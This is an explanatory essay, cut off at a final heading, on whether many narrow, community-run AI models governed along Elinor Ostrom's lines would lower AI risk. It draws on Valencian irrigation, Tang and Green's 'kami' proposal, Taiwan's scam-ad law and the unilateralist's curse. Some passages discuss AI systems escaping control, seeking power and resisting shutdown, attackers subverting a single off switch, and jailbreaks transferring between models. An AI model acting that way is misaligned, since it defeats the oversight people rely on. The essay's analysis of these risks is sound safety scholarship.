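# Polycentric governance and AI risk: would many narrow, community-run models be safer?

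## Ostrom's findings and the proposal for many community-run AI models

In polycentric governance, several decision-making bodies are formally independent but adjust to one another under some shared rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the idea famous through her work on fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals, for which she received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Some writers now want to apply it to artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build and control the most capable AI models, and users have little say in how the models behave or when they are withdrawn. These writers propose many narrow models instead, each serving one community (a town, a hospital, a fishing cooperative) whose members could inspect, correct and retire it. Some advocates call such models *kami*, after the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular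 place.

Spreading control of AI among many communities protects people against the errors and ambitions of any one company, but it may also give more people control of a dangerous technology. Whether it would reduce the risk of catastrophe and misuse or only shift it depends partly on facts about AI and partly on Ostrom's findings, which show that communities can govern themselves under certain conditions, but not in general.

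### The tragedy of the commons

Ostrom was answering "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 paper by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share it, and each added cow earns its owner 100 coins but does 200 coins' worth of damage to the grass. The owner keeps the 100 coins and bears only a tenth of the damage, 20 coins, so adding the cow is worthwhile. The same is true for every herder, but if all ten add a cow, each gains 100 coins and loses 200. Hardin thought the herders could not solve this themselves and that someone outside had to impose a solution. Most economists agreed, and argued mainly over whether the solution was private property or government control.

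The pasture is a common-pool resource, like a fishery, forest or groundwater basin, because it is hard to exclude users and one person's use leaves less for others. National defence doesn't qualify because one resident's safety takes nothing from another's, and a loaf of bread doesn't because the baker can easily withhold it. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2010) pointed out that a government, a private owner or a community may own a common-pool resource, or it may have no owner. Hardin's pasture fits only the last case, which is called open access. A governed commons has members, rules, and penalties for people who break them.

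Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager divided ownership into the rights to enter a resource, harvest from it, manage it, exclude others from it and sell any of these rights. Many commons lasted for generations even though no user could sell their rights. In the fisheries and irrigation systems that Ostrom's colleagues studied, the rights to manage and exclude mattered more than the right to sell.

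Ostrom also objected to modelling resource users as suspects in a prisoner's dilemma, because the police stop suspects from talking to each other, whereas herders and fishers meet all the time and can change their own rules. In laboratory experiments, anonymous subjects who could not communicate overharvested much as the theory predicts, while subjects who could talk took less and earned more in total.

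But talk alone does not keep a canal running for centuries. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom explained why theorists had expected self-government to fail. Rules benefit everyone in the group, including those who didn't help agree on them, so each member has a reason to leave that work to others. Monitoring presents the same problem, because anyone who guards the canal at night also protects the neighbours who don't. People who cannot solve the original problem of sharing a resource should therefore be unable to solve the problems of making rules and monitoring. Yet some groups did, while others in similar circumstances did not.

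### The eight design principles

To find out what separated them, Ostrom's team at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies. She expected to find particular rules that went with success. She found none. The team had recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could join and 112 about who could take what, and the rules that went with success differed from place to place. So she looked for something more general, features that the long-lived systems shared and the failures lacked. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, listed eight of these and called them design principles, although she did not believe that the farmers and fishers had had any such list in mind. In plain terms:

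1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take bears some proportion to what they put in.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who watch over the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
5. A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.
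6. Users and officials can settle their disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of something larger, local bodies sit within larger bodies that deal with what passes between them.

Later researchers, who compared the list with about a hundred field studies, kept it largely intact and split three of the principles in two.

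The principles all rely on the fact that many people will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe that most others follow it too. Clear boundaries and visible monitoring support that belief, and people have less reason to resent a rule that they helped to write and that shares the burden fairly. The fifth principle puzzled Ostrom, who had spent fifteen years studying police forces and knew the economics of crime. In that theory, a penalty deters an offence only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, exceeds the gain. The first fines in many of these communities were far too low for that. Ostrom's explanation was that offenders learn from a small fine that somebody noticed and would probably notice again, while everyone else learns that cheating gets noticed. A small fine also leaves the offender inside the group, which matters when the offence was a mistake or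 an act of desperation.

The seventh principle is that the state recognises a group's right to organise. Without that recognition, members who lose a vote can call in outside officials to overturn it. The group then has to rely on near-unanimous decisions and can hardly change its rules.

### The irrigators of Valencia

One of Ostrom's main cases was the *huerta* of Valencia, an irrigated plain of about 16,000 hectares on Spain's dry Mediterranean coast. Eight large canals carry water there from the river Turia, mostly to plots of less than a hectare. Eighty-four farmers served by two of the canals met in a monastery on 29 May 1435 to write down who had a right to the water, how they would share it in good years and bad, and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Many of the customs they recorded were already old.

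Membership depends on holding irrigated land, which means fields that had water before the Christian conquest of 1238. Other fields have no claim to water, or a claim only when it is plentiful. Each irrigated plot has a right to water in proportion to its size. When the river is low, as it usually is, water passes down each canal in a fixed order, and each farmer takes what his crops need on his turn, provided he wastes none. In a severe drought, the crops that most need water come first, regardless of the usual order. The landholders on each canal meet every two or three years to elect a syndic, the canal's chief executive, who must own and farm land on that canal. They also elect a committee, which decides, among other things, when to shut the canal for maintenance.

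The syndic employs ditch-riders, guards who patrol the banks, but farmers do much of the monitoring while they work. A farmer who misses his turn must wait for the next round, so as his turn approaches he works in the fields nearest the canal. From there he can see how much water the farmer ahead of him is taking, and whether the ditch-rider, whose wages he helps to pay, is doing his job. The syndic also watches the ditch-riders, and can lose his own post if he allocates water unfairly.

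Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, the water court, which meets on Thursdays at noon outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia's cathedral. The court describes its procedure in *Operation*. A canal guard summons the accused and presents the case, or introduces the farmer who made the complaint. Everyone speaks for himself, in Valencian, without lawyers or papers. The judges are the syndics of the canals, eight of them by the court's count (Ostrom counted seven). The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the deliberation, and if the accused farms on the right bank of the river, syndics from the left bank propose the sentence. The penalty, however, comes from the ordinances of the accused's own canal. The court's decision cannot be appealed.

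The best evidence on the size of the penalties comes from Castellón, an irrigated district with nearly the same institutions. Its books of fines survive for 1443, when there were 441 fines, and 1486, when there were 499. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Most fines were a few pennies at most, and two-thirds of the people fined in a given year did not appear in the book again. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 opportunities a year to steal water, and compared this with roughly 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards will have missed some thefts, but even if they missed three in every four, the farmers passed up about 97 per cent of their opportunities to steal.

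After the trials the syndics meet again as a different body, joined by the representative of one more canal. This body handles matters that no canal can settle alone, such as when to bring in the low-water routine, how far to open the gates, and what to do about releases from the reservoir upstream. A Water Commissioner has authority over the syndics in these matters and decides their disputes with the neighbouring Moncada canal. This upper level divides the river but does not retry water thieves or write the rules of each canal. The Spanish state accepts the arrangement. The constitution of 1978 provides for customary courts, and the judiciary act of 1985 names this one, according to the preamble to a law in the official gazette, BOE (2021).

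Historians have since qualified this story. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, compared the accounts on which Ostrom relied with research from the 1980s onwards. Water users did run their canals with real autonomy, in concert with towns and royal officials, but the picture of peasant democracies that hardly ever changed did not hold for all the Valencian *huertas* between the thirteenth and eighteenth centuries. According to its website, the Tribunal de las Aguas still requires members to have a reputation as an "honourable man", and it announced its first woman judge only in October 2025. Valencia is therefore good evidence that users can police a shared resource for a very long time with support from higher authorities, but much weaker evidence that they did so as equals.

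### What makes governance polycentric

The canals, the court and the commissioner make up a small polycentric system. The term "polycentric" entered the study of government through a dispute about American cities. Mid-twentieth-century reformers saw "organized chaos" in metropolitan areas' overlapping towns, counties and special districts, and wanted one government for each area. Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband and collaborator), Tiebout and Warren (1961) disagreed. In a passage that Elinor Ostrom quoted in her Nobel lecture, they called such an area polycentric because it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They treated whether the centres also formed a *system* as a question of fact. Centres do so to the extent that they take one another into account by competing, making contracts, cooperating, or taking their conflicts to some central body.

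Eleven years later, in *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) admitted that the 1961 article had "seriously neglected" the role of rules. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who seems to have coined the term, had described independent units that adjust to one another *within a general system of rules*. In a market, for example, traders need no commander, but without property law and enforceable contracts their independence produces theft and fraud rather than trade. Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, therefore included the rules in their definition: many decision centres with limited and autonomous powers, operating under an overarching set of rules.

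That clause separates polycentric governance from mere fragmentation. In *Seeing Polycentrically*, Blomquist and Schröder call an arrangement with many centres and no coordination a "polycentric mess". They consider an arrangement closer to monocentric if one authority can create and abolish every unit and fix how each works, however many units there are. They also don't treat coordination as good in itself, since cartels and criminal syndicates coordinate very well.

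Some definitions of polycentric governance also require good results. In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis (2016) requires that the interactions produce a stable social order that captures efficiencies of scale and supports self-government. He acknowledges that real systems fall short of this ideal, and he lists inequality between groups and failures of coordination among the usual defects. The thinner definition is more useful for judging a proposal, though, because if success is part of the meaning of the word, nobody can ask whether a polycentric arrangement would succeed.

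The units in a polycentric system also need not be small. Vincent Ostrom named three conditions for such a system to perform efficiently: the size of each unit matches the reach of the problem it handles, units cooperate where joint work is beneficial, and some other body can resolve conflicts between them. The Ostroms' research on American police forces supports the first. In Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere, the researchers never found a large central department that outperformed small ones in similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas did better when only a few producers ran the radio networks and crime laboratories. Blomquist and Schröder give an example closer to the concerns of AI safety. Treatment of a lake's drinking water has to work every time because a mistake could start an epidemic, while the managers of the same lake's water level can experiment. It may make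 sense to give the two tasks to different bodies with different standards.

### Base models, open weights and two kinds of narrowness

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. The first and most expensive round of training produces a base model, a general system from which developers can make many specialised versions. One way to specialise it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A fishing cooperative that wanted a model to explain catch limits would be very unlikely to train one from scratch. It would fine-tune someone else's base model, or leave the weights unchanged and add standing instructions and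 filters.

The cooperative's control over the model then depends on who holds the weights. Some developers keep them on their own servers and sell access, which lets them log what customers do, alter the model, cut off a user or shut the model down. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. With open weights, the cooperative can correct its model without asking permission, and no company can take the model away. But the developer also cannot recall a copy from someone who is using it to do harm.

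In this debate, a "narrow" model can be narrow in ability or in permission. A model is narrow in ability if it cannot do tasks outside its field. For example, a program trained only on tide tables and catch records cannot write a computer virus. A model is narrow in permission if it could do other tasks but its rules or software restrict it, as with a general chatbot instructed to discuss only fishing. Much of what the base model learned remains in the chatbot's weights, so it stays on topic only as long as the instructions, filters or fine-tuning work. Both kinds could be labelled a "fisheries model", and a member of the cooperative might not be able to tell them apart in ordinary use. A model that reads regulations and explains its advice in conversation more or less needs a general base model, so most community-run models would probably be narrow in permission only.

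### Distributed oversight and distributed possession

AI models pose two overlapping kinds of risk. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use a model to do harm, from petty fraud to designing a pathogen. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm so large or irreversible that society cannot learn from it by trial and error. The pathogen would involve both risks, and the fraud only the first. An AI system that escaped its operators' control and did lasting damage on a vast scale would be a catastrophe that nobody intended. A community may be able to deal with one kind of risk but not the other. In Castellón, people could learn from fines of a few pennies because a stolen turn of water deprived the neighbours of only part of a harvest, and everyone was still there the following season.

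People also use "polycentric AI" for two different arrangements. In one, many bodies oversee AI. Regulators, courts, outside auditors and the communities that use a model each have some power to inspect it, object to it or order a change, even if a few companies hold all the weights. In the other, many bodies possess AI, and each holds weights that it can run and alter on its own machines. Either can exist without the other. A company could keep the only copy of a model and still answer to a dozen independent inspectors. Ten thousand people could download the same open weights with no rules between them and no one overseeing them. A town could also oversee a model that a company possesses, by setting the purpose and limits of the model while it runs on the company's servers.

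A community-run model distributes oversight by definition, since a defined community decides its purpose, rules and retirement. It distributes possession only if the community also holds the weights. Ostrom's evidence is mostly about distributing oversight. The irrigators she studied on the Turia shared the power to monitor, judge and make rules, but none of them could copy the river and run the copy under their own rules, as someone who holds a model's weights can.

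## The case that many limited models lower the risk

The best-developed plan for community-run models would distribute both oversight and possession of them. It comes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and current cyber ambassador, and Caroline Green, director of research at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They want schools, clinics, unions and towns to run their own small AI systems, which they think would make AI safer as well as more democratic. Tang (2026) contrasts the plan with a scenario made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system trains a more capable successor, which trains another, until the latest can pursue some arbitrary goal at humanity's expense. Everyone's fate would then depend on a single system, which Tang and Green would rather nobody built.

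### The kami and the 6-Pack of Care

Tang calls each of these small AI systems a kami because a Shinto river spirit does not try to run the forest as well. The word is also a loose abbreviation of "knowledge artefact management intelligence". Tang describes a kami as running on an ordinary laptop. The people it serves keep its memory and its record of sources, and they can replace the language model inside it. People who can't afford a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory would oversee their kami without possessing it, using a company's servers provided the company keeps no data.

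The rules for running a kami make up the 6-Pack of Care, which builds on the political theorist Joan Tronto's five phases of care. Tang and Green turn each phase into a demand on whoever deploys an AI system. Deployers must find out what the people closest to a problem can see (attentiveness) and name who answers for failures (responsibility). The system must work, and outsiders must be able to audit it (competence). People it harms must be able to force a repair (responsiveness), and users must be free to leave and take their data with them (solidarity). Tang and Green added a sixth demand, symbiosis, which keeps each system local and temporary. According to their project, Civic AI, Tronto's scheme had nothing to stop many caring systems from competing until one dominated.

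Civic AI gives the example of a bot that helps a community after a flood. Its licence covers only flood relief and lasts six weeks. The bot keeps personal data for 90 days unless the person agrees to a transfer. When a housing problem crosses the local border, the bot passes it to a regional system and logs the reason. In the sixth week it hands its maps, tests and institutional records to the housing office and then shuts down. Its computing power and reach are capped throughout, and exceeding a cap triggers a pause and a review. Nobody may widen the bot's scope without new authority and local consent.

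Residents also write tests for the system. If a kami fails a community's test of how faithfully it translates, for instance, it pauses automatically. The supplier pays money into escrow before launch and forfeits some of it if it breaks the contract. Valencian irrigation has many of the same features, including clear boundaries, monitoring by users, and a higher body for problems that cross from one canal to the next. Unlike the irrigation system, a kami has an end date.

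### How small systems could limit harm

Suppose that a thousand towns depend on one AI system, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in any year. On average, ten towns a year suffer, but in any given year either none do or all thousand do. If each town instead had its own system with the same 1 per cent chance of failure, the average would still be ten towns a year. But if the failures were independent, the chance of all thousand towns suffering in the same year would be practically zero.

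Civic AI describes this as limiting the "blast radius". The total harm in the example is the same, but it comes in amounts small enough for society to recover from, and the 990 unaffected towns can help the other ten. That is a real advantage for catastrophic risk, but it assumes that each failure harms only one town. With a thousand systems, at least one is almost certain (99.996 per cent) to fail in a given year. A faulty flood map in one town does little damage to the rest, but one system that helps somebody make a pathogen could harm all of them.

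Many separate systems are also harder to capture. In its FAQ, Civic AI warns that a world with a single scheme for controlling AI would have "one utility function to subvert, one constitution to reinterpret" and one off switch to disable. The attacker could be a hacker, a hostile government, the company's own managers or the AI system itself. If thousands of communities held their own models on their own hardware, an attacker who took over one would still have to take over the others. This seems to be the strongest of the project's arguments, because it doesn't require the communities to be especially wise or careful. It does require them to hold the weights, because a town whose kami runs on a company's servers would lose control of it if someone captured the company.

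Using many different models may also limit attacks that spread by imitation. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may not work on a neighbour's model with different training and rules. In a speech at Oxford in March 2026, Tang compared a single dominant AI system to a field planted with one crop, which one blight can destroy. The protection depends on how different the models are, and communities that fine-tune the same base model may all inherit its weaknesses.

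Tang and Green also expect communities to notice problems sooner. AI companies employ red teams to attack a system and find its faults before the public does. A red team in California would probably miss a mistranslated word of Hakka, a language of southern China and Taiwan, but a Hakka-speaking patient might notice it at once. The farmers of Valencia had the same advantage over any inspector from the capital. Local tests should therefore be good at catching harms that local people feel, but they would be much less useful against someone who quietly used a model to plan harm to strangers.

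The remaining argument is that limited goals give an AI system less reason to seek power. Almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach after a shutdown. A capable AI system with such a goal may therefore gather power and resist its operators, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. A kami has a small job, a fixed budget and an end date, so extra power should be of little use to it, and Civic AI proposes that the system treat its own shutdown as a success. For large problems such as cancer, the project would use several specialised systems, none of them instructed to cure cancer by whatever means worked. One would simulate how proteins fold, another would help clinics share what they know, and another would guide patients through their treatment.

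The engineer Eric Drexler made a similar proposal years earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued against picturing very advanced AI as a single mind with a single set of goals. AI developers build systems that perform tasks, and as the systems improve they take over more tasks, including the development of new AI systems. Drexler called the end point Comprehensive AI Services. Together, the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, but a translation service, for example, could translate superbly without long-term plans of its own.

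Drexler wrote about how AI systems might work and said much less about who should own them. One company could sell every service on the list. Drexler also accepted that people could build general agents, and a customer may well prefer one agent that does everything to fifty narrow services. Tang and Green add an account of who sets each system's limits and who checks them.

The flood bot's licence, caps and end date limit what it is permitted to do, but not necessarily what it is able to do. Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* argues for systems that are narrow in ability too, and draws on two well-known AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio wants to build systems that predict and explain without pursuing goals, so that people decide separately which actions to allow. Yann LeCun favours specialists over general systems. The argument for specialists rests partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, according to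 which no learning method beats all others on every class of problem. The theorem supports specialists less than it appears to, because it averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, whereas the problems people bring to an AI model have much in common. For example, a model that reads well can help with both tax forms and flood warnings.

Tang's argument about catastrophic misuse relies on the models' narrow abilities. Communities would train small models for Taiwanese, Hakka or Indigenous languages, or for Verilog, a language for designing chips. Tang argues that such models are unlikely to become so capable that they synthesise a virus by accident. That is plausible, but misuse is deliberate. Somebody who wants to make a virus will look for a model that is good at biology, and adding community models for other tasks would not make that model unavailable.

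### Concentrated power as the main danger

A group of mostly Google DeepMind researchers arrived at a similar design from a different starting point. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) object to an assumption behind much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, is that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one set of values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), for example, would have AI follow what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. On this view, present disagreements are mostly mistakes, and a clever enough system could work out what people would agree on without them.

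Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's rule about parallel lines, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They choose to do without the axiom, partly because some moral and political disagreements persist among people who have plenty of education, information and time. Another reason is that people can't easily tell which of their own rules are vital to cooperation and which are mere custom, since breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. Leibo and colleagues also fear that anyone who builds a single vision of the good into a powerful AI system will end up imposing it on everybody who disagrees. They point out that societies have long managed without such agreement, with the help of courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise. The quilt in the title is the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress, in which people sew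 different patches together instead of discovering one deep truth.

They propose four principles for AI:

- **Contextual grounding:** an AI system needs to know its setting. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant and unacceptable from technical support.
- **Community customization:** communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
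- **Continual adaptation:** systems keep learning what is appropriate from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have some authority over how a system should behave.

These principles would not stop an AI system from seeking power, and Leibo and colleagues don't claim they would. They expect some people and some AI systems to seek power in any complex society. They most fear that one of them, or a close-knit coalition, will concentrate overwhelming power. They doubt that anyone can remove the motive from every person and machine, so they would put more effort into institutions that can monitor and penalise whoever is growing too strong.

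This is a persuasive argument against giving one company or one AI system control of everything, but it covers only some catastrophes. A very small community could start a pandemic without dominating the others. Moral disagreement also doesn't explain much about that danger, since communities with opposite ideas of fairness can still agree that they don't want a pandemic. Leibo and colleagues reply that people who agree on survival will still argue about which safety measures are worth their cost and who should pay, and that each group can benefit from the precautions of others while skipping its own. This is the free-rider problem that Ostrom's irrigators had to solve. Leibo and colleagues say that AI safety may need new systems of rewards and penalties to solve it, but they don't design one.

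They also allow for communities to adapt a common base model, whose provider would maintain the fundamental safety guardrails while developers adjusted the model's behaviour for each setting. The quilt distributes oversight much more than possession of the models, so a few companies could still hold all the most capable weights.

### Taiwan's campaign against scam advertisements

Tang's main evidence that ordinary people can steer AI is Taiwan's response to AI-generated scam ads, as described in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025). In March 2024, Tang saw one of many such ads on Facebook, in which a fake Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, gave investment advice in Mandarin. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random people, 447 citizens who mirrored the population deliberated in groups of ten, and parliament unanimously supported new laws within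 months. By 2025, Tang writes, "the scam ads were gone".

Official records confirm the outline of this story, but not all the details. The deliberation took place online on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. In its report on the event, *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs counts 1,760 valid replies to the text messages, fewer than one for every hundred messages sent. The organisers selected participants by sex, age and region to match the population, and recruited some people directly from digital industries. The citizens watched two short videos, talked in 44 groups and asked eight experts questions. They answered a survey before and after.

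The participants did not mirror the population in education or work. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 people stayed throughout and completed both surveys. About 88 per cent of them had a college or graduate degree. About 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for their work, although the organisers had aimed for 54 per cent, the share among Taiwanese workers. Few older people with little schooling took part, although one would expect them to be among the more likely victims of scams that impersonate people such as Jensen Huang.

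The topic was also much wider than scam advertisements. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, a co-organiser, lists four questions about false information in general: whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users and raise standards. Afterwards, 85 per cent of participants agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility and 86 per cent agreed that the government should, so the survey evidently let them agree with both. About 86 per cent supported heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI, and 90 per cent wanted labels or watermarks on AI-generated content. Support for most measures fell slightly after the discussion, but support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points,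 to 56 per cent.

In the Oxford speech, Tang said that participants had debated how platforms should verify advertisers and who should be liable when a deepfake costs someone money, and that 85 per cent had endorsed the core package. The ministry reported no survey result on either question and no vote on a package. Participants did ask how Taiwan could make foreign companies pay fines, and whether the fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. The participants gave the government good evidence that voters would accept tough regulation, but the surviving survey results don't show that they devised the law.

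Some of Taiwan's rules on such advertisements were older than the deliberation. A securities law already restricted fake investment advertisements on online platforms by October 2023, when the Taipei Times (2023) reported on the penalties police would apply under it. Taiwan also passed legislation that year requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in the trade magazine Carrier Management (2025).

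Nearly seven weeks after the deliberation, the cabinet approved a wider package (Focus Taiwan, 2024, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*). Parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July. The law firm Winkler Partners explains in *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* that the act requires the operators of Google, Facebook, TikTok and the messaging service LINE to verify who publishes and who pays for an advertisement, and to make sure that advertisements disclose any use of deepfakes. Once they learn of a suspected scam, they have 24 hours to remove or block it. A platform that fails to do so may have to compensate the victims jointly with the fraudsters. Fines run from about $7,000 to $345,000, and the government can restrict access to the platform for serious or repeated breaches. The duty to verify and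 disclose advertisers' identities began on 1 January 2025.

Tang credits this process with a 94 per cent fall in advertisements that impersonate someone. The ministry gave Reuters the same figure, along with a 96 per cent fall in investment scams. The Taipei Times (2025) reported an earlier ministry count, consistent with both figures, in which fake celebrity advertisements fell from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 a week about a year later. All these figures come from the ministry that enforces the law, and it attributed the weekly fall to its own AI scanning of online content.

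The scam advertisements had not disappeared. Facebook removed more than 38,000 of them in the first quarter of 2025, according to Taiwan's police, Taiwan News reported. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed another 26,000 in the second quarter, or about 2,000 a week, and that July the police still described investment scams as prevalent on social media, in another report by the Taipei Times (2025). In September 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that Meta had proactively removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024, or almost 90,000 a week. Fraudsters evidently kept trying, but the number of removals depends partly on how hard a company looks, so a high number doesn't rule out a large fall in what users see.

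Meta's internal documents, which Reuters reviewed, give a lower estimate. The company's tests found that verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent in the few markets that required it, such as Taiwan and Singapore, though many of the blocked advertisements then ran in other countries. The ministry's scanning, public reports of fraud and faster removals may explain some of the difference between 29 and 94 per cent, and the two figures may also measure different things. Scam advertisements in Taiwan probably did fall sharply, but it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the new law, let alone to the 447 citizens.

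The documents also suggest that Meta complied because of the threatened fines. Taiwanese regulators told the company that it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, and its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan. No town or fishing cooperative could make that threat. The remedy was a national law with large penalties for a few multinational companies, and it involved no community-run model. AI helped the citizens by transcribing and summarising what they said. Taiwan is therefore a promising example of public participation in regulating technology companies, but it does not show whether a community can run its own model safely, or whether a thousand such models would be safer than one.

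### What the proponents concede

Tang and Green intend the kami to supplement other safety work. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from Green's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes existing methods for keeping AI under human direction as "indispensable" and presents Civic AI as a complement to them. Tang accepts that many local systems would be less efficient than one system for everything, and that open models can make malicious use easier. To address malicious use, Tang would have citizens check the models that their communities run, but those checks would not cover a person who downloaded the same weights and kept them at home.

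The project also recognises that a kami could become dangerous without leaving its assigned field. A system that handled all of a town's housing, for example, might become so hard to replace that the council no longer dared to switch it off. Civic AI proposes that outsiders verify the resource caps and audit the system, because the system's own reports might be wrong. The project adds that caps and timers control a system only while it is running. If training had rewarded persistence or resistance to correction, the limits would have to contain tendencies that were still there. Even a specialised model that reports honestly and has no goals of its own could be used by a monopoly or an authoritarian state as easily as by a democracy.

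Civic AI's FAQ calls Taiwan "one favourable case", and the project wants trials in places with weaker institutions and deeper divisions. It has not settled who decides a community's boundaries or who may pass a problem to a higher level. These are large gaps in a plan for nested institutions. The farmers of Valencia, by contrast, knew which fields had a right to water and which body dealt with the whole river. The framework also excludes weapons and battlefield AI, which the project says need separate rules.

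Civic AI's biggest concession is that its framework can't guarantee that nobody else builds an unlimited AI system. It assumes that someone will try, and calls the framework "partial protection" that makes such a system less likely and easier to recognise. If one did appear, the project hopes that thousands of independent communities would leave it no central point to seize. They might keep their clinics running and continue to organise themselves while larger institutions failed. But a kami's limits bind only the people who adopt it, and the FAQ gives no method for stopping a builder who refuses.

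## The case that many models spread or multiply the risk

Critics of the plan start with the problem of a builder who refuses to accept limits, and they make three independent arguments. First, the more people hold a dangerous technology, the more likely one of them is to misuse or misjudge it. Second, AI systems with limits may lose out to systems without them. Third, people may gradually lose control of their economies and governments even if no AI system seizes power.

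### The unilateralist's curse

Having more groups hold a model can increase the risk even when all of them have good intentions. Suppose five towns each hold the weights of a model that is very good at designing vaccines but could also help someone design a virus. Each town must decide whether to publish the weights. All five want what is best for the world, and publishing would do more harm than good. Four towns recognize this and keep the weights private. The fifth overestimates the benefits and publishes, so the weights become public despite the other four towns' caution.

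*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. When anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, and a larger group will probably include someone more optimistic. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, partly for hunting, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

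In the paper's model, each member estimates the value of an action, with a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, a single member has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead. With only four members, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is one member's chance of going ahead and N is the number of members. It also gives the figures below, including those for an action three times as harmful.

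| Holders who can act alone | Chance that someone acts, true value −1 | Chance that someone acts, true value −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 74% |

At least one of a handful of large AI companies would therefore more likely than not make the milder mistake, so the curse is already a problem under the present arrangement. The number of holders matters most when the action is very harmful. In that case, five companies would almost certainly all refrain, but at least one of a thousand towns would probably go ahead.

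These figures assume that towns err independently. Towns that relied on the same experts would tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra town would add less risk. But Tang and Green want communities to judge for themselves. That independence makes it harder for an attacker to capture all of them, but also more likely that at least one gets a decision badly wrong.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes that the unilateralist's curse afflicts every group of agents. Holders who know about the curse can correct for it without talking to each other, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two holders should act only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. Holders need a rough idea of how many others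 could act to set this threshold, and that is hard to know once anyone can download the weights.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history instead. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them would probably have voted against it. This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Nearly all past mavericks lacked the means to kill millions of people, so the historical record mostly shows what happens when societies can survive a maverick's mistakes.

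Bostrom and colleagues recommend that holders share information, vote, or defer to a common institution, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, American microbiologists similarly paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year. The laboratories stayed independent but accepted a shared rule, which is close to what the Ostroms meant by polycentric governance. The curse is therefore mainly an argument against having many centres without effective common rules.

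Such rules are hard to establish. If each country makes its own, the most permissive country decides for the rest, so the curse applies between countries too. A participant may also vote and then ignore the result. Requiring everyone's consent to a safety rule creates the opposite problem, because the community that most underestimates the danger can block the rule, as a single permanent member can veto a UN Security Council resolution.

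### The vulnerable world hypothesis

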